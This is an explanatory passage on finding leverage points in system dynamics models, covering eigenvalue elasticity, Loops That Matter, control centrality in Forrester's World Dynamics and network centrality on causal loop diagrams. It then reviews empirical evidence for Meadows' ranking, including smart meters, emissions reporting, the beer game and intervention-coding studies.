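Paradigms have no equation, but the choice of model has measurable consequences. In the manufacturing company, the number of driver nodes depended on whether the state variables belonged to people or to the links between them. The closest practice to the power to transcend paradigms is perhaps to run both models and distrust any plan that works in only one.

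## What do formal tools find when applied to system dynamics models?

Forrester's model of a city in *Urban Dynamics* contains 43,722,744 feedback loops, according to *Finding the Loops that Matter* (2020), too many for anyone to pick out the important ones by looking at the diagram. Since the 1970s, system dynamics practitioners have therefore developed tools that use a model's equations to identify which loops produce its behaviour. More recently, a few researchers have applied driver nodes and control centrality to the same kind of model, hoping to find leverage points from the diagram alone.

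### Eigenvalue elasticity

The older tools rely on eigenvalues, which determine how fast each component of a disturbance grows or dies out. Let g be the gain of a link or a loop, meaning its strength. The elasticity of an eigenvalue λ is the percentage by which it changes when g changes by 1%:

ε = (∂λ/∂g) × (g/λ)

A modeller picks the eigenvalue that produces the behaviour of interest, such as a slow recovery, and looks for the loop with the largest elasticity in absolute value.

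The better governed of the two AI-run hiring offices makes a small example. Write h for the number of people its AI system hires a week per unit of excess backlog, and r for the rate at which it lets extra staff go. The eigenvalues solve

λ² + rλ + h = 0

With r = 0.3 and h = 0.02, they are −0.1 and −0.2. Differentiating the equation gives

∂λ/∂r = −λ / (2λ + r)

∂λ/∂h = −1 / (2λ + r)

The slow eigenvalue, −0.1, determines how long a backlog lingers. For this one 2λ + r is 0.1, so the elasticities are

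for r: 1 × 0.3 / (−0.1) = −3

for h: −10 × 0.02 / (−0.1) = 2

If the AI system hires 1% more people for a given backlog, the office recovers about 2% faster. If it lets extra staff go 1% faster, the office recovers about 3% more slowly. The rate of letting staff go therefore has the larger effect, and the manager should reduce it, though she might never look at it if she is worried about hiring. Both numbers belong to negative loops, one that corrects the backlog and one that corrects the staff level, but strengthening the second slows recovery. Meadows' list puts both loops in eighth place, so the manager can't use it to decide which one to weaken.

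Elasticities hold only for small changes. Doubling h, for example, makes the eigenvalues complex, and the backlog then dips slightly below its usual level before it settles. Elasticities also compare equal percentage changes, although a 1% change in one number may be much harder to make than a 1% change in another.

Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, accept that elasticities can reveal leverage points as well as causes if the model is accurate, but they object to the method on practical grounds. It requires more linear algebra than many modellers know. As currently implemented, it also needs equations without jumps or kinks, whereas social models often contain thresholds and caps. Before the modeller Rogelio Oliva could analyse his own model of service quality, he had to remove a stock and rewrite some equations, which changed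 the simulation results.

### Loops That Matter

Schoenberg and colleagues propose a simpler method, Loops That Matter, which uses only the values that a simulation produces anyway. At each time step, every link from a variable x to a variable z gets a score:

link score = |Δₓz / Δz| × (sign of Δₓz / Δx)

Here Δz is the actual change in z, and Δₓz is the change that would have happened if x alone had changed. In their example, z = 2x + y, and x rises from 5 to 7 while y rises from 4 to 5. z rises by 5, of which x contributes 4, so the link from x scores 4/5 and the link from y scores 1/5. For a flow into or out of a stock, the score is the flow divided by the stock's net flow, with a minus sign for outflows.

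A loop's score is the product of the link scores around it. The loop's share of the model's behaviour at that moment is its score divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the loop scores. A loop or set of loops is dominant when its share is at least half.

Schoenberg and colleagues tested this on a standard model of how a product spreads by word of mouth. At the start, one person in a market of a million has the product. A positive loop drives growth because adopters persuade others, and a negative loop slows it because fewer people are left to persuade. The positive loop's share is 53.5% after 9.5 years and 48.8% an eighth of a year later, when the negative loop has the larger share. The switch happens where the curve of adopters stops getting steeper, and older methods place it there too.

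A campaign to make adopters more talkative would therefore have a large effect in the third year and almost none in the thirteenth. The leverage of a given place in the system can change over time, which a fixed ranking like Meadows' can't represent.

The method ranks loops but doesn't directly rank the things people could change. A link from a quantity that stays constant scores zero by definition. In the word-of-mouth model, how often people meet is a constant, so its link scores zero even though it sets the pace of the whole process. A modeller who knows which loop is dominant still has to work out what would strengthen or weaken it.

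*Seamlessly Integrating Loops That Matter into Model Development and Analysis* (2020) reports that Loops That Matter and eigenvalue elasticity give matching results on the same models. Loops That Matter has been part of Stella Architect, a commercial modelling program, since 2020 (*The Concept of Average Loop Impact as a System-Wide Measure*, 2020). Nobody can score every loop in a model as large as the one in *Urban Dynamics*, so the program has to search for strong ones. *Finding the Loops that Matter* describes a search that will probably find strong loops but may miss the strongest.

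### Driver nodes in World Dynamics

Loop tools need a working simulation. In *Controlling complex policy problems*, Schoenenberger and Tanase (2017) wanted a quick way to screen a model for leverage points using only its structure, because modellers otherwise find them largely by trial and error. They chose World Dynamics, Forrester's 1971 model of the world, which has five stocks: population, capital, natural resources, pollution, and the fraction of capital devoted to agriculture.

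They first left out the lookup tables, which give the shape of the model's nonlinear relationships. Everything else became a node, including 20 parameters and a total of 39 flows and intermediate quantities, such as the effect of crowding on births. The resulting network had 64 nodes and 93 links. They used maximum matching to find that it needed 34 driver nodes, or 53% of the total.

A network usually has several smallest sets of driver nodes. Schoenenberger and Tanase found that 20 nodes belonged to every such set and that all 20 were parameters. The nodes in only some of the sets were nearly all multipliers, such as the effect of pollution on deaths. No stock or flow needed an input of its own.

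They also calculated each node's control centrality, the share of all 64 dimensions that it can steer by itself. Seven nodes tied for the highest score, 0.44. Five of these were parameters: land area and the normal values of population density, capital investment, capital depreciation and resource use. The four lowest-scoring nodes, at 0.02 or 0.03, were quality of life and three quantities that feed into it.

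To test the scores, Schoenenberger and Tanase picked four of the top seven nodes at random and compared them with the bottom four. They raised each of the eight by 10% in a separate simulation and judged by eye how far the curves for the five stocks moved from Forrester's original run. Raising the low-scoring nodes had no effect on any stock, while raising any of the four high-scoring nodes clearly changed the path of population. Raising the normal rate of capital investment also changed the type of behaviour, so that population oscillated and gradually settled instead of overshooting and then declining.

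### Why the parameters came first

At face value, this reverses Meadows' ranking. The indispensable nodes are all numbers, which she ranks last, and changing one of them changed the behaviour of the whole world model.

But the first of these results follows from the way people draw such models. Nothing in the model affects a parameter, so no arrow enters it and every set of driver nodes includes it. Schoenenberger and Tanase say this is unsurprising. Parameters would be driver nodes even in a model where they hardly mattered. For instance, the normal value of quality of life is one of the 20 indispensable drivers and one of the four nodes with no effect on any stock.

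Five of the 20 are initial values, such as the population at the start of the simulation. The matching includes them as places for an input, although nobody can change a past population.

The test with 10% changes is also weaker than it looks, because no chain of arrows leads from any of the four low-scoring nodes to a stock. Quality of life, which measures how people are doing in Forrester's model, scores 0.02, or one dimension out of 64, because it influences only itself. The other three lead only to quality of life. Even raising the four by 1,000% would have left the stocks unchanged, so the simulations confirmed only that nodes with no path to a stock don't affect the stocks.

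The other 60 nodes all score between 0.38 and 0.44, or between 24 and 28 dimensions. Control centrality clearly separates connected nodes from disconnected ones but hardly distinguishes among the connected ones. It also puts quality of life at the bottom, though this is arguably the one quantity in the model that people would want to improve.

The differences are so small that single scores are worth checking. Schoenenberger and Tanase score normal population density at 0.44 in their main table but 0.38 in their appendix. The lower score would move it from the top group to the bottom of the connected nodes. The higher score must be right, because the parameter acts only on crowding, which can steer 27 dimensions. A parameter with a single outgoing arrow can steer itself plus whatever the next node can steer, so normal population density can steer 28. Land area enters the model at the same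 point and also scores 28.

The study can't show that Meadows' higher leverage points are weaker than numbers, because the network has no nodes for rules, goals or paradigms. It compares numbers with each other and with the quantities they affect. Her caveat about parameters also allows for the striking result for capital investment. The normal investment rate controls the gain of a positive loop, because it governs how quickly capital builds up, and capital raises the standard of living, which encourages more investment. Arguably, the caveat would have covered any number that proved powerful, but the controllability analysis didn't single out capital investment either, since it gave six other nodes the same score.

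### A retest and a lake

Schoenenberger, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Analysis of System Dynamics Models*, ran a fairer test on the same model. They drew five parameters at random from the nine with the lowest scores, most of which do affect the stocks, and compared them with the five highest. Again they raised each by 10% and judged the population curve by eye. All five high scorers changed it noticeably. Of the low scorers, only the normal fraction of capital in agriculture did. This is better evidence for control centrality than the original test, because most of the low scorers could have had an effect. (It also confirms the score for population density, which it gives as 0.4375.)

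Then they raised the top five parameters together. The large effect of capital investment disappeared because the other changes cancelled it. A government that acted on every item in a ranking like this at once could end up close to where it started.

Their other model, which has 22 nodes, describes phosphorus in a shallow lake that can suddenly turn from clear to murky as algae take over. Four parameters can each steer nine dimensions, and eight can each steer seven. Schoenenberger and colleagues raised the four high-scoring parameters and four of the low-scoring ones by 10%, and each change moved the phosphorus curve. The low-scoring parameters shifted it earlier or later. Two of the high-scoring ones, the phosphorus that farming brings in and the phosphorus that leaves in farm products, changed its shape. The other two didn't change the shape in this way, so a high score was at best a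 hint that a parameter would.

Control centrality also doesn't show which direction to push, so it wouldn't have helped Forrester's managers, who pushed hard on the right place in the wrong direction. In World Dynamics, 82 separate chains of arrows lead from the normal investment rate to population. More investment raises population along 42 of them and lowers it along the other 40. The diagram alone can't determine which effect is larger, because that depends on the strength and timing of every link.

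Schoenenberger and colleagues also changed the model's structure by adding three links, so that capital investment reduced deaths, pollution and the use of natural resources. Population then grew in almost a straight line until the end of the simulation instead of collapsing. This fits Meadows's view better than the parameter results do, since new links create new feedback loops. But the comparison between structure and parameters isn't fair, because a 10% increase in a parameter is modest, while the modeller can make a new link as strong as they like. Nobody has shown that investment could cut deaths, pollution and resource use at once by that much.

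Schoenenberger and colleagues point out that all of this evidence comes from two models. They recommend the method mainly for large models, where inspecting every parameter by hand is impractical. That seems reasonable for a first sift, as long as someone simulates the candidates afterwards.

### Arrows with two meanings

A more basic problem is what the 34 driver nodes are supposed to control. In the networks that Lin's theorem describes, an arrow from x to y means that x affects how fast y changes. *Structural Control Analysis of System Dynamics Models* (2020) points out that most arrows in a system dynamics diagram instead mean that y depends on x directly and at once.

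Suppose that x acts on both y and z, and that y also acts on z. If all three are stocks and someone has an input to x, then

x' = u

y' = px

z' = qx + ry

The columns of the rank test are (1, 0, 0), (0, p, q) and (0, 0, rp). They are independent, so one input can bring the three stocks to any combination of levels. If y and z are instead intermediate quantities, like the effect of crowding on births, the same arrows mean

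y = px

z = qx + ry = (q + rp)x

Now x determines the other two variables at every moment, so no input to x can set them separately. The diagram is the same in both cases, but the number of variables someone can control independently falls from three to one.

In World Dynamics, only the five stocks are state variables in the usual sense. The model calculates births at any moment from population, the normal birth rate and a few multipliers. A claim that 34 inputs can steer all 64 nodes to any combination of values therefore includes combinations that break the model's equations, such as a high birth rate, a large population and no births. It would be more useful to know which inputs can steer the five stocks, but we can't tell that from the 53% figure.

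Delays can lead to the opposite mistake. *Structural Control Analysis of System Dynamics Models* warns that an uncontrollable model can appear controllable if the modeller overlooks the stock hidden in a delay and treats the delayed variable as one that responds immediately.

The same work gives a rule for telling inputs from parameters. Take a firm that adjusts its stock S towards a desired level D over an adjustment time T, so that the adjustment is

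(D − S) / T

If D rises by one unit, the adjustment rises by 1/T whatever the firm's stock S, so D is an input. The effect of changing T is −(D − S)/T², which depends on S, so T is a parameter. By this rule, the normal birth rate in World Dynamics is a parameter because it multiplies population, and so are the other normal rates that multiply a stock. Many of the 2017 study's indispensable drivers are therefore not places where an input can be applied.

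*Structural Control Analysis of System Dynamics Models* adds that inputs change the level at which stocks settle but parameters don't. This is true of the firm, which eventually reaches its desired stock whatever T is. But the looseness of the bath's plug is a parameter, and it changes the level at which the water settles, so the rule based on the equation is safer.

Desired levels, which are goals only in the sense that a thermostat setting is one, are therefore natural places for inputs. In the standard model of a firm with goods in its warehouse and more on order, someone who could set either of the two desired levels could in principle steer both stocks, but the firm's inability to order a negative quantity prevents this. If the firm could send back goods on order, setting the desired level of orders would give full control of both stocks, while setting the desired warehouse level would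 still give only partial control.

*Structural Control Analysis of System Dynamics Models* argues that a good social model should not be fully controllable, whereas engineers see limits on control as a nuisance. If suitable inputs could take a model through any history, including impossible ones, it would explain nothing about the history that happened. Modellers add floors, ceilings and lookup tables to keep their variables within a realistic range.

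This is a good argument about models, but it makes a failed controllability test harder to interpret. The test may fail because people can't steer the real system to some state, or because a modeller drew a lookup table that flattens out too early. A wrong model can also be as rigid as a right one, so limits alone don't make a model credible.

### Ranking the factors on a diagram

Many teams draw a causal loop diagram with residents, doctors or officials but never write equations. To decide where to intervene, they often borrow measures of importance from the study of social networks. *Leverage analysis* (Murphy and Jones, 2020) proposed such "leverage measures" for designers. *A systems thinking approach to understanding youth active recreation* used software to find the most linked and most central factors, then sorted them into four levels based partly on Meadows' list.

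Crielaard, Quax and colleagues (2023), in *Using network analysis to identify leverage points based on causal loop diagrams*, found 29 papers that used network measures in this way, 22 of them from 2021 or later. They examined the two most common measures, betweenness centrality and closeness centrality. Betweenness centrality measures how often a factor lies on the shortest chain of arrows between two others, and researchers take a high value as a sign of an important go-between. Closeness centrality is high if a factor is only a few steps from the rest, which researchers take as a sign that its influence spreads quickly.

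Crielaard and colleagues drew five diagrams of one system, in which people's weight and a group's idea of normal weight influence each other. The first was a simplified version of a published diagram. Of the other four, one had added intermediate steps, one had those steps plus quantities such as age and height, one merged eating and exercise into a single factor, and one left out a factor that was only the difference between two others. Every choice was defensible. The equations with and without that last factor would even be numerically equivalent, so a simulation would give identical results.

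The rankings nevertheless shifted from one diagram to another. By betweenness, the group's norm ranked above individual weight in the first diagram, which would favour a campaign aimed at the whole community. Adding intermediate steps reversed this order, which would favour helping individuals change their diets. The rankings also depended on whether the software took account of the direction of the arrows, which changed the top factors by closeness in all five diagrams.

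In the small benefits agency, as it was before parliament began responding to complaints, staff and software have equal betweenness because each lies on one of two equally short chains from funding to the backlog. Suppose a careful modeller adds "claims decided" between staff and the backlog. The shortest chain from funding to the backlog now runs through software alone, so software has twice the betweenness of staff. But staff can now steer four dimensions, while software can still steer only three, so staff has the higher control centrality. One added variable is enough to make software rank higher on betweenness and staff rank higher on control centrality, although the agency itself has not changed.

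One version of closeness, which follows the arrows, ranked the same factor first in four of the five diagrams. Crielaard and colleagues suspect this is a coincidence. Because the diagrams are all variations on a single one, they can't rule out that this version is more reliable, but they have other reasons to doubt all such measures. Both betweenness and closeness assume that influence takes the shortest route. In a causal diagram, influence travels along every route at once, and it may come back around a loop to strengthen or cancel itself. The measures also ignore the signs on the arrows, so they don't lower the score of a factor that raises both an outcome people want and one they don't, although no intervention on that factor can improve both.

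The measures also treat every factor as the same kind of thing. That is fair for people in a social network, but a diagram of obesity may contain both the body's energy use and the marketing strategies of global food companies. It may also list those strategies separately from special offers in a local shop, though one partly contains the other. The measures score one factor at a time, so they can't predict what happens when someone changes several. Control centrality had this limitation when applied to the five parameters of World Dynamics.

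Crielaard and colleagues add that Meadows' more powerful places to intervene, such as loops, rules, goals and paradigms, are arguably not individual factors. Ranking the factors on a diagram therefore excludes them from the start. A search for loops would at least include two of her twelve places.

*Screening potential leverage points in complex systems using an analytical framework*, from 2026, continues the practice more cautiously. It proposes a different measure, eigenvector centrality, to choose candidates from large diagrams, then checks which feedback loops they belong to. It acknowledges that a diagram alone can't prove that something is a leverage point and leaves that to later simulation. Crielaard and colleagues had suggested that eigenvector centrality might suit such diagrams better, though they still preferred simulation.

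### Simulating a diagram without data

*Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)* presents a way to simulate a causal loop diagram without data. The user labels each variable as a stock, an intermediate quantity or a constant. The program turns the diagram into equations, draws the strength of each link at random from a range that agrees with the sign on the arrow, and simulates each possible intervention. It repeats the draws and simulations, 100 times by default, to produce a spread of outcomes for each intervention. If one intervention beats another under nearly all the draws, the choice between them doesn't depend much on the missing numbers. If the spreads overlap, the user knows which numbers would be worth measuring.

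Simulating a diagram with random link strengths takes account of signs, loops, delays and the difference between stocks and other variables, which a centrality ranking does not. *Diagrams-to-Dynamics (D2D)* reports one comparison of both methods with a model built from the same diagram and fitted to data. The simulations agreed with that model better than centrality did, and they helped to separate strong interventions from weak ones.

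Crielaard and colleagues cite a study of Alzheimer's disease that ranked the factors on a causal loop diagram and suggested social relationships and physical activity as promising leverage points. *Simulating the multicausality of Alzheimer's disease with system dynamics* describes a simulation model with 33 factors and 148 links, fitted to data from two studies. In that model, sleep quality and depressive symptoms had the largest effects on cognitive decline instead. The model's predictions agreed with 77% of 44 statements based on observational studies and with seven of nine based on randomised trials. This agreement is respectable, but the model's ranking of factors could still easily be wrong.

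Random strengths don't remove the dependence on how someone draws the diagram. Suppose the program picks every strength at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. A direct link from staff to the backlog then has an average strength of 0.5. If the modeller adds "claims decided" in between, the effect is the product of two such strengths and averages 0.25, so staff would look half as powerful because of an extra step in the diagram. The user can prevent this by setting the ranges for individual links, but only if she notices the problem and has some idea of the true strengths.

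People who know the system can supply some of that knowledge and judge which factors anyone can change. Schoenenberger and Tanase drew partly on work by Penn, Knight and colleagues, who had used driver nodes in the Humber region of England, where the aim was to develop an economy based on biological materials. Penn, Knight and colleagues built a fuzzy cognitive map, a causal diagram whose links carry rough strengths, with local stakeholders. In a setting like this, a port manager or a councillor can cross off the list any driver nodes that nobody in the region can influence, such as the world oil price. The matching algorithm can't do that, and in World Dynamics it left five initial values on the list.

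## Is there evidence that the higher places on the list work better?

Unlike World Dynamics, real institutions have rules, goals and paradigms that can be changed. Researchers have checked several of the examples Meadows used, run experiments on how people handle feedback, and sorted hundreds of interventions by their place on her list.

### The meter in the front hall

Meadows uses the story about electricity meters to argue for information flows, which she ranks sixth. She heard it at a conference in Kollekolle, Denmark, in 1973, according to the endnotes of *Thinking in Systems*, which cite no study. The book places the houses near Amsterdam and puts the difference in electricity use at one third, while her essay gives 30%.

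Smart meters have since allowed a test on a far larger scale. British households that get one are offered a display that shows their energy use in real time. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Monitoring smart meter energy savings using the National Energy Efficiency Data-Framework* (2024) compares homes that received smart meters between 2015 and 2018 with similar homes that kept traditional ones. It covers 20 groups of homes, sorted by supplier and year, with a sample of 10,000 from each. In the first year, electricity use fell by between 1.0% and 3.4% relative to the comparison homes, with a median of 2.5%. At the median rate, a household that uses 3,000 kilowatt-hours a year would save 75 kilowatt-hours, compared with 900 at the rate in Meadows' story. In the third year, the savings were still between 2.4% and 2.9%. Some of the savings may have come from the accurate bills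 and installers' advice that the programme also provided, rather than from the display.

Dutch results suggest that Meadows was right that people use less energy when they can see how much they are using. Waag's *Smart meter saves less energy then expected* reports that smart meters in the Netherlands produced energy savings of less than 1%, compared with an expected 3.5%. Dutch households had to pay extra for a display, and the meter itself was usually in a closet. OECD OPSI, an international observatory of public-sector innovation, describes a Dutch trial in which households with a display used 2.2% less electricity and 6.9% less gas than a control group. The trial found no effect from apps or emails intended for the same purpose.

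Larger savings tend to come from small or short trials. Aydin, Kok and Brounen (2015) found an 18% drop among 150 households on the island of Texel, who had displays for two three-month periods. Hemmes and Papyrakis report a difference of 6–7 percentage points in a one-month test, but they compared customers who took part with customers who didn't. *Home energy monitors may not cut electricity use* (Edwards, 2010) describes a Dutch study that followed households for 15 months and found that the savings did not last.

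Keen volunteers can probably save a lot of energy when they get feedback. In a column from May 2000, Meadows described how the mileage meter in her new hybrid car had changed the way she drove. She got 71 miles per gallon on her last tank. Her other figures imply an average of about 49 over the rest of the car's first 1,600 miles, so she had cut her fuel use per mile by about 31%. She suspected that well-placed feedback was all it would take to change the world. But she had just bought a fuel-saving car and cared a lot about the climate, and most people who receive a smart meter haven't shown that kind of interest.

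Reviews of many trials agree with the British data. Delmas, Fischlein and Asensio combined 156 field trials from 1975 to 2012 and found that information reduced electricity use by an average of 7.4%, with smaller savings in the more rigorous studies. *Prices, information and nudges for residential electricity conservation*, which covers 52 studies published since 2005 and 713,002 households, argues that 1.9–3.9% is more realistic for incentives of all kinds. Making electricity use visible does reduce it, but by about a tenth of what the story suggests.

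Many trials in the same literature tested information against money, which allows a rare comparison between two places on the list. Meadows ranks subsidies last, six places below information. In *Meta-analysis on comparative impact of behavioral, information, and monetary interventions*, Khanna, Danilenko and colleagues (2026) found that labels and information did about as well as money in getting people to buy efficient appliances, while loans had no discernible effect. They warn that the results may be too favourable, because many of the studies asked people what they would buy instead of observing what they bought. For energy use, Delmas and colleagues found that financial feedback and incentives raised consumption, though other reviews disagree.

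Even if information and rebates have the same effect, information could still have more leverage, because a label usually costs less than a rebate. The trials seldom report costs well enough to confirm this. The cost also depends on timing. Putting the meter in the hall of a house under construction costs almost nothing, whereas Britain had to install tens of millions of new meters.

### Reported emissions and measured air

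Meadows' case for the Toxics Release Inventory is stronger than the meter story because it rests on a published record. But factories report their own emissions, the law doesn't require them to take measurements, and many of the figures are estimates. Reported emissions fell 40% by 1990, but a change in how a factory estimates its emissions can lower the reported figure even if actual emissions stay the same.

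*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported emissions with readings from government air monitors. When reported emissions fell sharply, the monitor readings did not always fall by a similar amount. The paper also tested the reported numbers against Benford's law, a pattern found in many sets of real measurements, in which about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit the pattern. These results are grounds for suspicion but don't prove false reporting, because rounding can also disturb the pattern, and monitors pick up pollution from traffic and other sources besides factories.

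There is better evidence that publication put pressure on firms. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the firms whose share prices fell most when their emissions became public later cut emissions more than other firms in the same industry. This study also relied on the firms' own reports. The inventory probably reduced pollution, but no one can say with confidence that the reduction was 40%.

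It is also unclear which place on the list the inventory is evidence for. Meadows counts it as an information flow, but Congress created it through a law that requires firms to report, which makes it a rule, one place higher. A voluntary register would have been a better test of information flows alone.

### Subsidised housing

*Thinking in Systems* supports its claim that subsidised housing harms cities by citing page 65 of *Urban Dynamics*, which reports the output of Forrester's model. In the model, people move between the city and a limitless outside world whose condition never changes, and anyone who leaves the city drops out of the calculation. A policy of demolishing cheap housing can therefore look successful because poor people have left the city, and it could not work in the same way if every city adopted it.

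Later research on real housing undermines the rest of the argument. Forrester assumed that new subsidised homes add to the stock of cheap housing, which attracts poor families and uses up land. Sinai and Waldfogel (2005), in *Do Low-Income Housing Subsidies Increase the Occupied Housing Stock?*, found that every three subsidised homes displace about two that private builders would otherwise have provided. On that estimate, a programme of 3,000 homes adds only about 1,000, so it should attract far fewer poor families and use up much less land than the number of homes built would suggest.

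*Who Wants Affordable Housing in Their Backyard?* (Diamond and McQuade, 2019) studied the areas around American housing developments funded through tax credits. In low-income neighbourhoods, the price of nearby homes rose by about 6.5% and crime fell. In richer neighbourhoods with few minority residents, prices fell by about 2.5%. The result for low-income neighbourhoods is nearly the opposite of what Forrester predicted for poor districts, but it doesn't fully refute him, because he was concerned with jobs across a whole city over decades, and Diamond and McQuade measured the immediate surroundings.

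The failure of this example actually helps Meadows' ranking, which puts subsidies last. If subsidised housing had ruined cities, a place she ranks as weak would have had an enormous effect. Researchers have found modest and mixed effects, which fit her ranking better.

### Pushing the wrong way in the laboratory

Forrester gave no data for his story about managers who push hard in the wrong direction, but researchers have now done many experiments on how people handle feedback. Many of these use the beer game, a supply chain simulation that MIT developed for teaching. Four players act as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and decide how much to order from the next player up the chain. Orders and deliveries take several weeks to arrive. Each week, a case in stock costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar.

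In the beer distribution game, customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight for the rest of the game. John Sterman, a system dynamics researcher at MIT, reports in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989) that this single increase set off huge swings in orders, which grew larger up the supply chain. Teams' costs averaged about ten times what they would have been under a simple, sensible ordering rule.

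The main reason was that players paid too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Suppose a retailer is 12 cases short and deliveries take four weeks. If she orders 12 extra cases every week until the first lot arrives, she will have ordered 48 extra cases to fill a gap of 12. She then cuts her orders, and the wholesaler sees demand collapse. Afterwards, most players blamed the customers and guessed that customer demand had gone up and down, when it had risen only once.

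This supports much of what Forrester said about companies, because the players' own policies produced the trouble and they blamed outsiders. It is weaker support for his claim that people push in the wrong direction. A retailer who runs short is right to order more, but she orders too much for too long, and the remedy for that is different from telling her to reverse course.

People make outright errors even on simpler tasks. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009), in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, showed people a graph of how many shoppers entered and left a department store each minute. Nearly everyone could tell when the most people were entering, but fewer than half could tell when the most people were inside, which is when the number leaving overtakes the number entering. Many picked the minute when the gap between the two lines was widest. Someone who reasons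 this way about a backlog would think it had peaked while it was still growing. Simpler graphs and small rewards did little to help.

In *Improving Stock-Flow Reasoning With Verbal Formats*, Fischer, Degen and Funke (2015) got better answers by presenting the same kind of problem in words instead of a graph. So part of the difficulty is in reading graphs, and people may understand stocks better than the original results suggest.

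Experimenters can alter the beer game as they like, so it also allows a direct, if artificial, test of some of Meadows' places. Steckel, Gupta and Banerji (2004), in *Supply Chain Decision Making*, shortened the delays in one version and let every player see what customers were buying in another. Shorter delays reduced costs. The extra information helped under some patterns of demand but not others, apparently because it could distract players from the orders they had to fill. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, got better results by letting players see each other's stocks. Orders then swung less, especially at the factory end.

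Buffers also worked. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2014) found that orders swung even when customer demand was constant and every player knew it, partly because players couldn't be sure what the others would do. Extra stock at the start reduced the swings.

In these experiments, delays and buffers, which Meadows ranks ninth and eleventh, had effects at least comparable to those of information. This is consistent with her reasoning, since she ranked them low for being hard to change, and in a game a delay is as easy to change as anything else. But the results show how much her ordering depends on that judgement about difficulty, which will differ between systems. For example, a software company can often shorten a delay in an afternoon.

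### Sorting interventions by depth

Another way to test the list is to collect many interventions, assign each to a place on the list and compare the results. Dorninger, Abson and colleagues (2020) came closest to doing this in a review of research on food and energy. They started with 1,906 articles and kept 301 that described or proposed a specific intervention for sustainability. They coded each intervention by Meadows' twelve places and by the four depths that Abson and Fischer's team proposed in 2017. An intervention could have more than one code. Of the depth codes, 41% were for parameters, 17% for feedbacks, 37% for design and 5% for intent.

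These figures partly support Meadows' complaint that attention goes to the bottom of the list, though design was a close second. Dorninger and colleagues add that the largest share of the design interventions concerned new knowledge, a focus they call almost a natural bias among scientists.

The review also coded the outcome of each intervention and found a strong statistical association between outcome and depth. Lower emissions, more efficient technology and new income came largely from interventions on parameters. More than half of the interventions whose outcome was a change in norms or paradigms targeted intent. The concrete improvements are therefore mostly at the shallow end of Meadows's list, which would count against her ranking if the review had measured effectiveness. But it recorded only categories of outcome, not amounts such as how far emissions fell, and some outcomes were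 what an article hoped for instead of what happened. It is also unsurprising that attempts to change norms were coded as having a change in norms as their outcome.

Public health researchers have mostly used a five-level version, the Intervention Level Framework, which runs from structural elements up to paradigms. In *Systems change for the social determinants of health*, Carey and Crammond (2015) applied both this framework and Meadows' full list to 168 recommendations from five major reports on health inequality. Of these, 122 were at the lowest level. Because these were only recommendations, Carey and Crammond had no outcomes to measure, but they still conclude that efforts aimed at weak leverage points can have only limited effectiveness. That conclusion comes from the framework, which already describes how effective each level is supposed to be.

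Their examples also show how hard it is to assign a recommendation to a place on the list. One recommendation, to provide good early education and childcare to all social groups, appears as an example of a paradigm change. With an added clause about reaching disadvantaged families, it appears again as an example of a buffer, nine places lower. They reasonably allowed several codes because recommendations have several aspects, but a recommendation coded as both deep and shallow is of little use for comparing the two kinds of intervention.

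Bolton, Whelan and colleagues (2022), in *The Public Health 12 framework*, adapted all twelve places for public health workers. They drew examples from more than 300 actions against childhood obesity in 31 Australian communities. They put a brochure about local sports in twelfth place, new drinking fountains in tenth, and a water-only policy for junior basketball in fifth. They found no real example for first place, so they used a hypothetical one.

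Bolton and colleagues' example of a paradigm change was a water authority that set out to make tap water taste better. They reasoned that the authority had widened its task from supplying safe water to supplying safe water that people want to drink. Someone else might call that a new goal or a product improvement. It is hard to see why it should rank above a health service that changed its mission from treating illness to keeping people well, which they put in third place.

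In describing their methods, none of the three teams gives a figure for how often coders agreed before discussing a case. Dorninger and colleagues tried their scheme on 12 papers, compared results and cross-checked later papers. Carey and Crammond both coded the recommendations and talked until they agreed. Bolton and colleagues held 25 meetings of about two hours each, and rewrote their definitions after an outside reviewer's coding exposed gaps. This work probably improved the codes, but discussion can also hide that two people would have read the same case differently.

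A raw percentage would not be enough either, because coders sometimes agree by luck. If two coders each used the four depths in the proportions that Dorninger and colleagues found, and chose at random, they would agree on about 34% of cases. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement on 70% of cases would then give (0.70 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or about 0.55, which most researchers would consider only moderate.

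### A paradigm shift only if it worked

Coders may use the result of an intervention to decide how deep it was, which is a more serious problem than disagreement. Bolton and colleagues' definitions encourage this. Twelfth place covers any increase or decrease in one isolated part of a system, whether or not it does any good, so a brochure that nobody reads still counts. Second place requires a shift in the fundamental beliefs of a whole population. If a campaign to change beliefs changes none, a coder who follows the definition would have to place it lower, perhaps twelfth.

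Counting only successful attempts can reverse a comparison. Suppose reformers try 100 times to change a paradigm and succeed five times, with a benefit of 40 units per success. They also try 100 times to change a rule and succeed 60 times, with a benefit of five units per success. The average attempt gains two units for paradigms and three for rules, so trying to change a rule is the better choice. But anyone who counts only the successes will put the benefit at 40 units for a paradigm change and five for a rule change, and conclude the opposite.

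Meadows drew her examples of the upper places from people who had already succeeded. She credited Reagan with changing the goal of government after he had served as president, and she cited people who had brought down empires. She did not count politicians who announced a new goal and lost.

Coders can avoid the trap by working from plans, as Carey and Crammond did when they coded recommendations instead of results. But they also inferred a paradigm change wherever a recommendation seemed to need one, so their top level partly reflects how difficult they thought a proposal would be. Case studies have the opposite weakness. *A complexity-informed in-depth case study into the sustainability and impact* of a youth dance group fills in the twelve places on the list after the event, and its evidence for a paradigm includes a co-ordinator's belief in what the group does for young people. That belief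 may well explain why the group has lasted, but it isn't the population-wide shift that the definition requires.

Defenders of the list can reply that this criticism misses its purpose. Meadows offered it as a prompt for thought and said it was not a recipe. A health department that uses the list to check its goals as well as its brochures can benefit even if goals aren't always the stronger place to intervene. Bolton and colleagues recommend their version partly as a way to find gaps in what a community is already doing.

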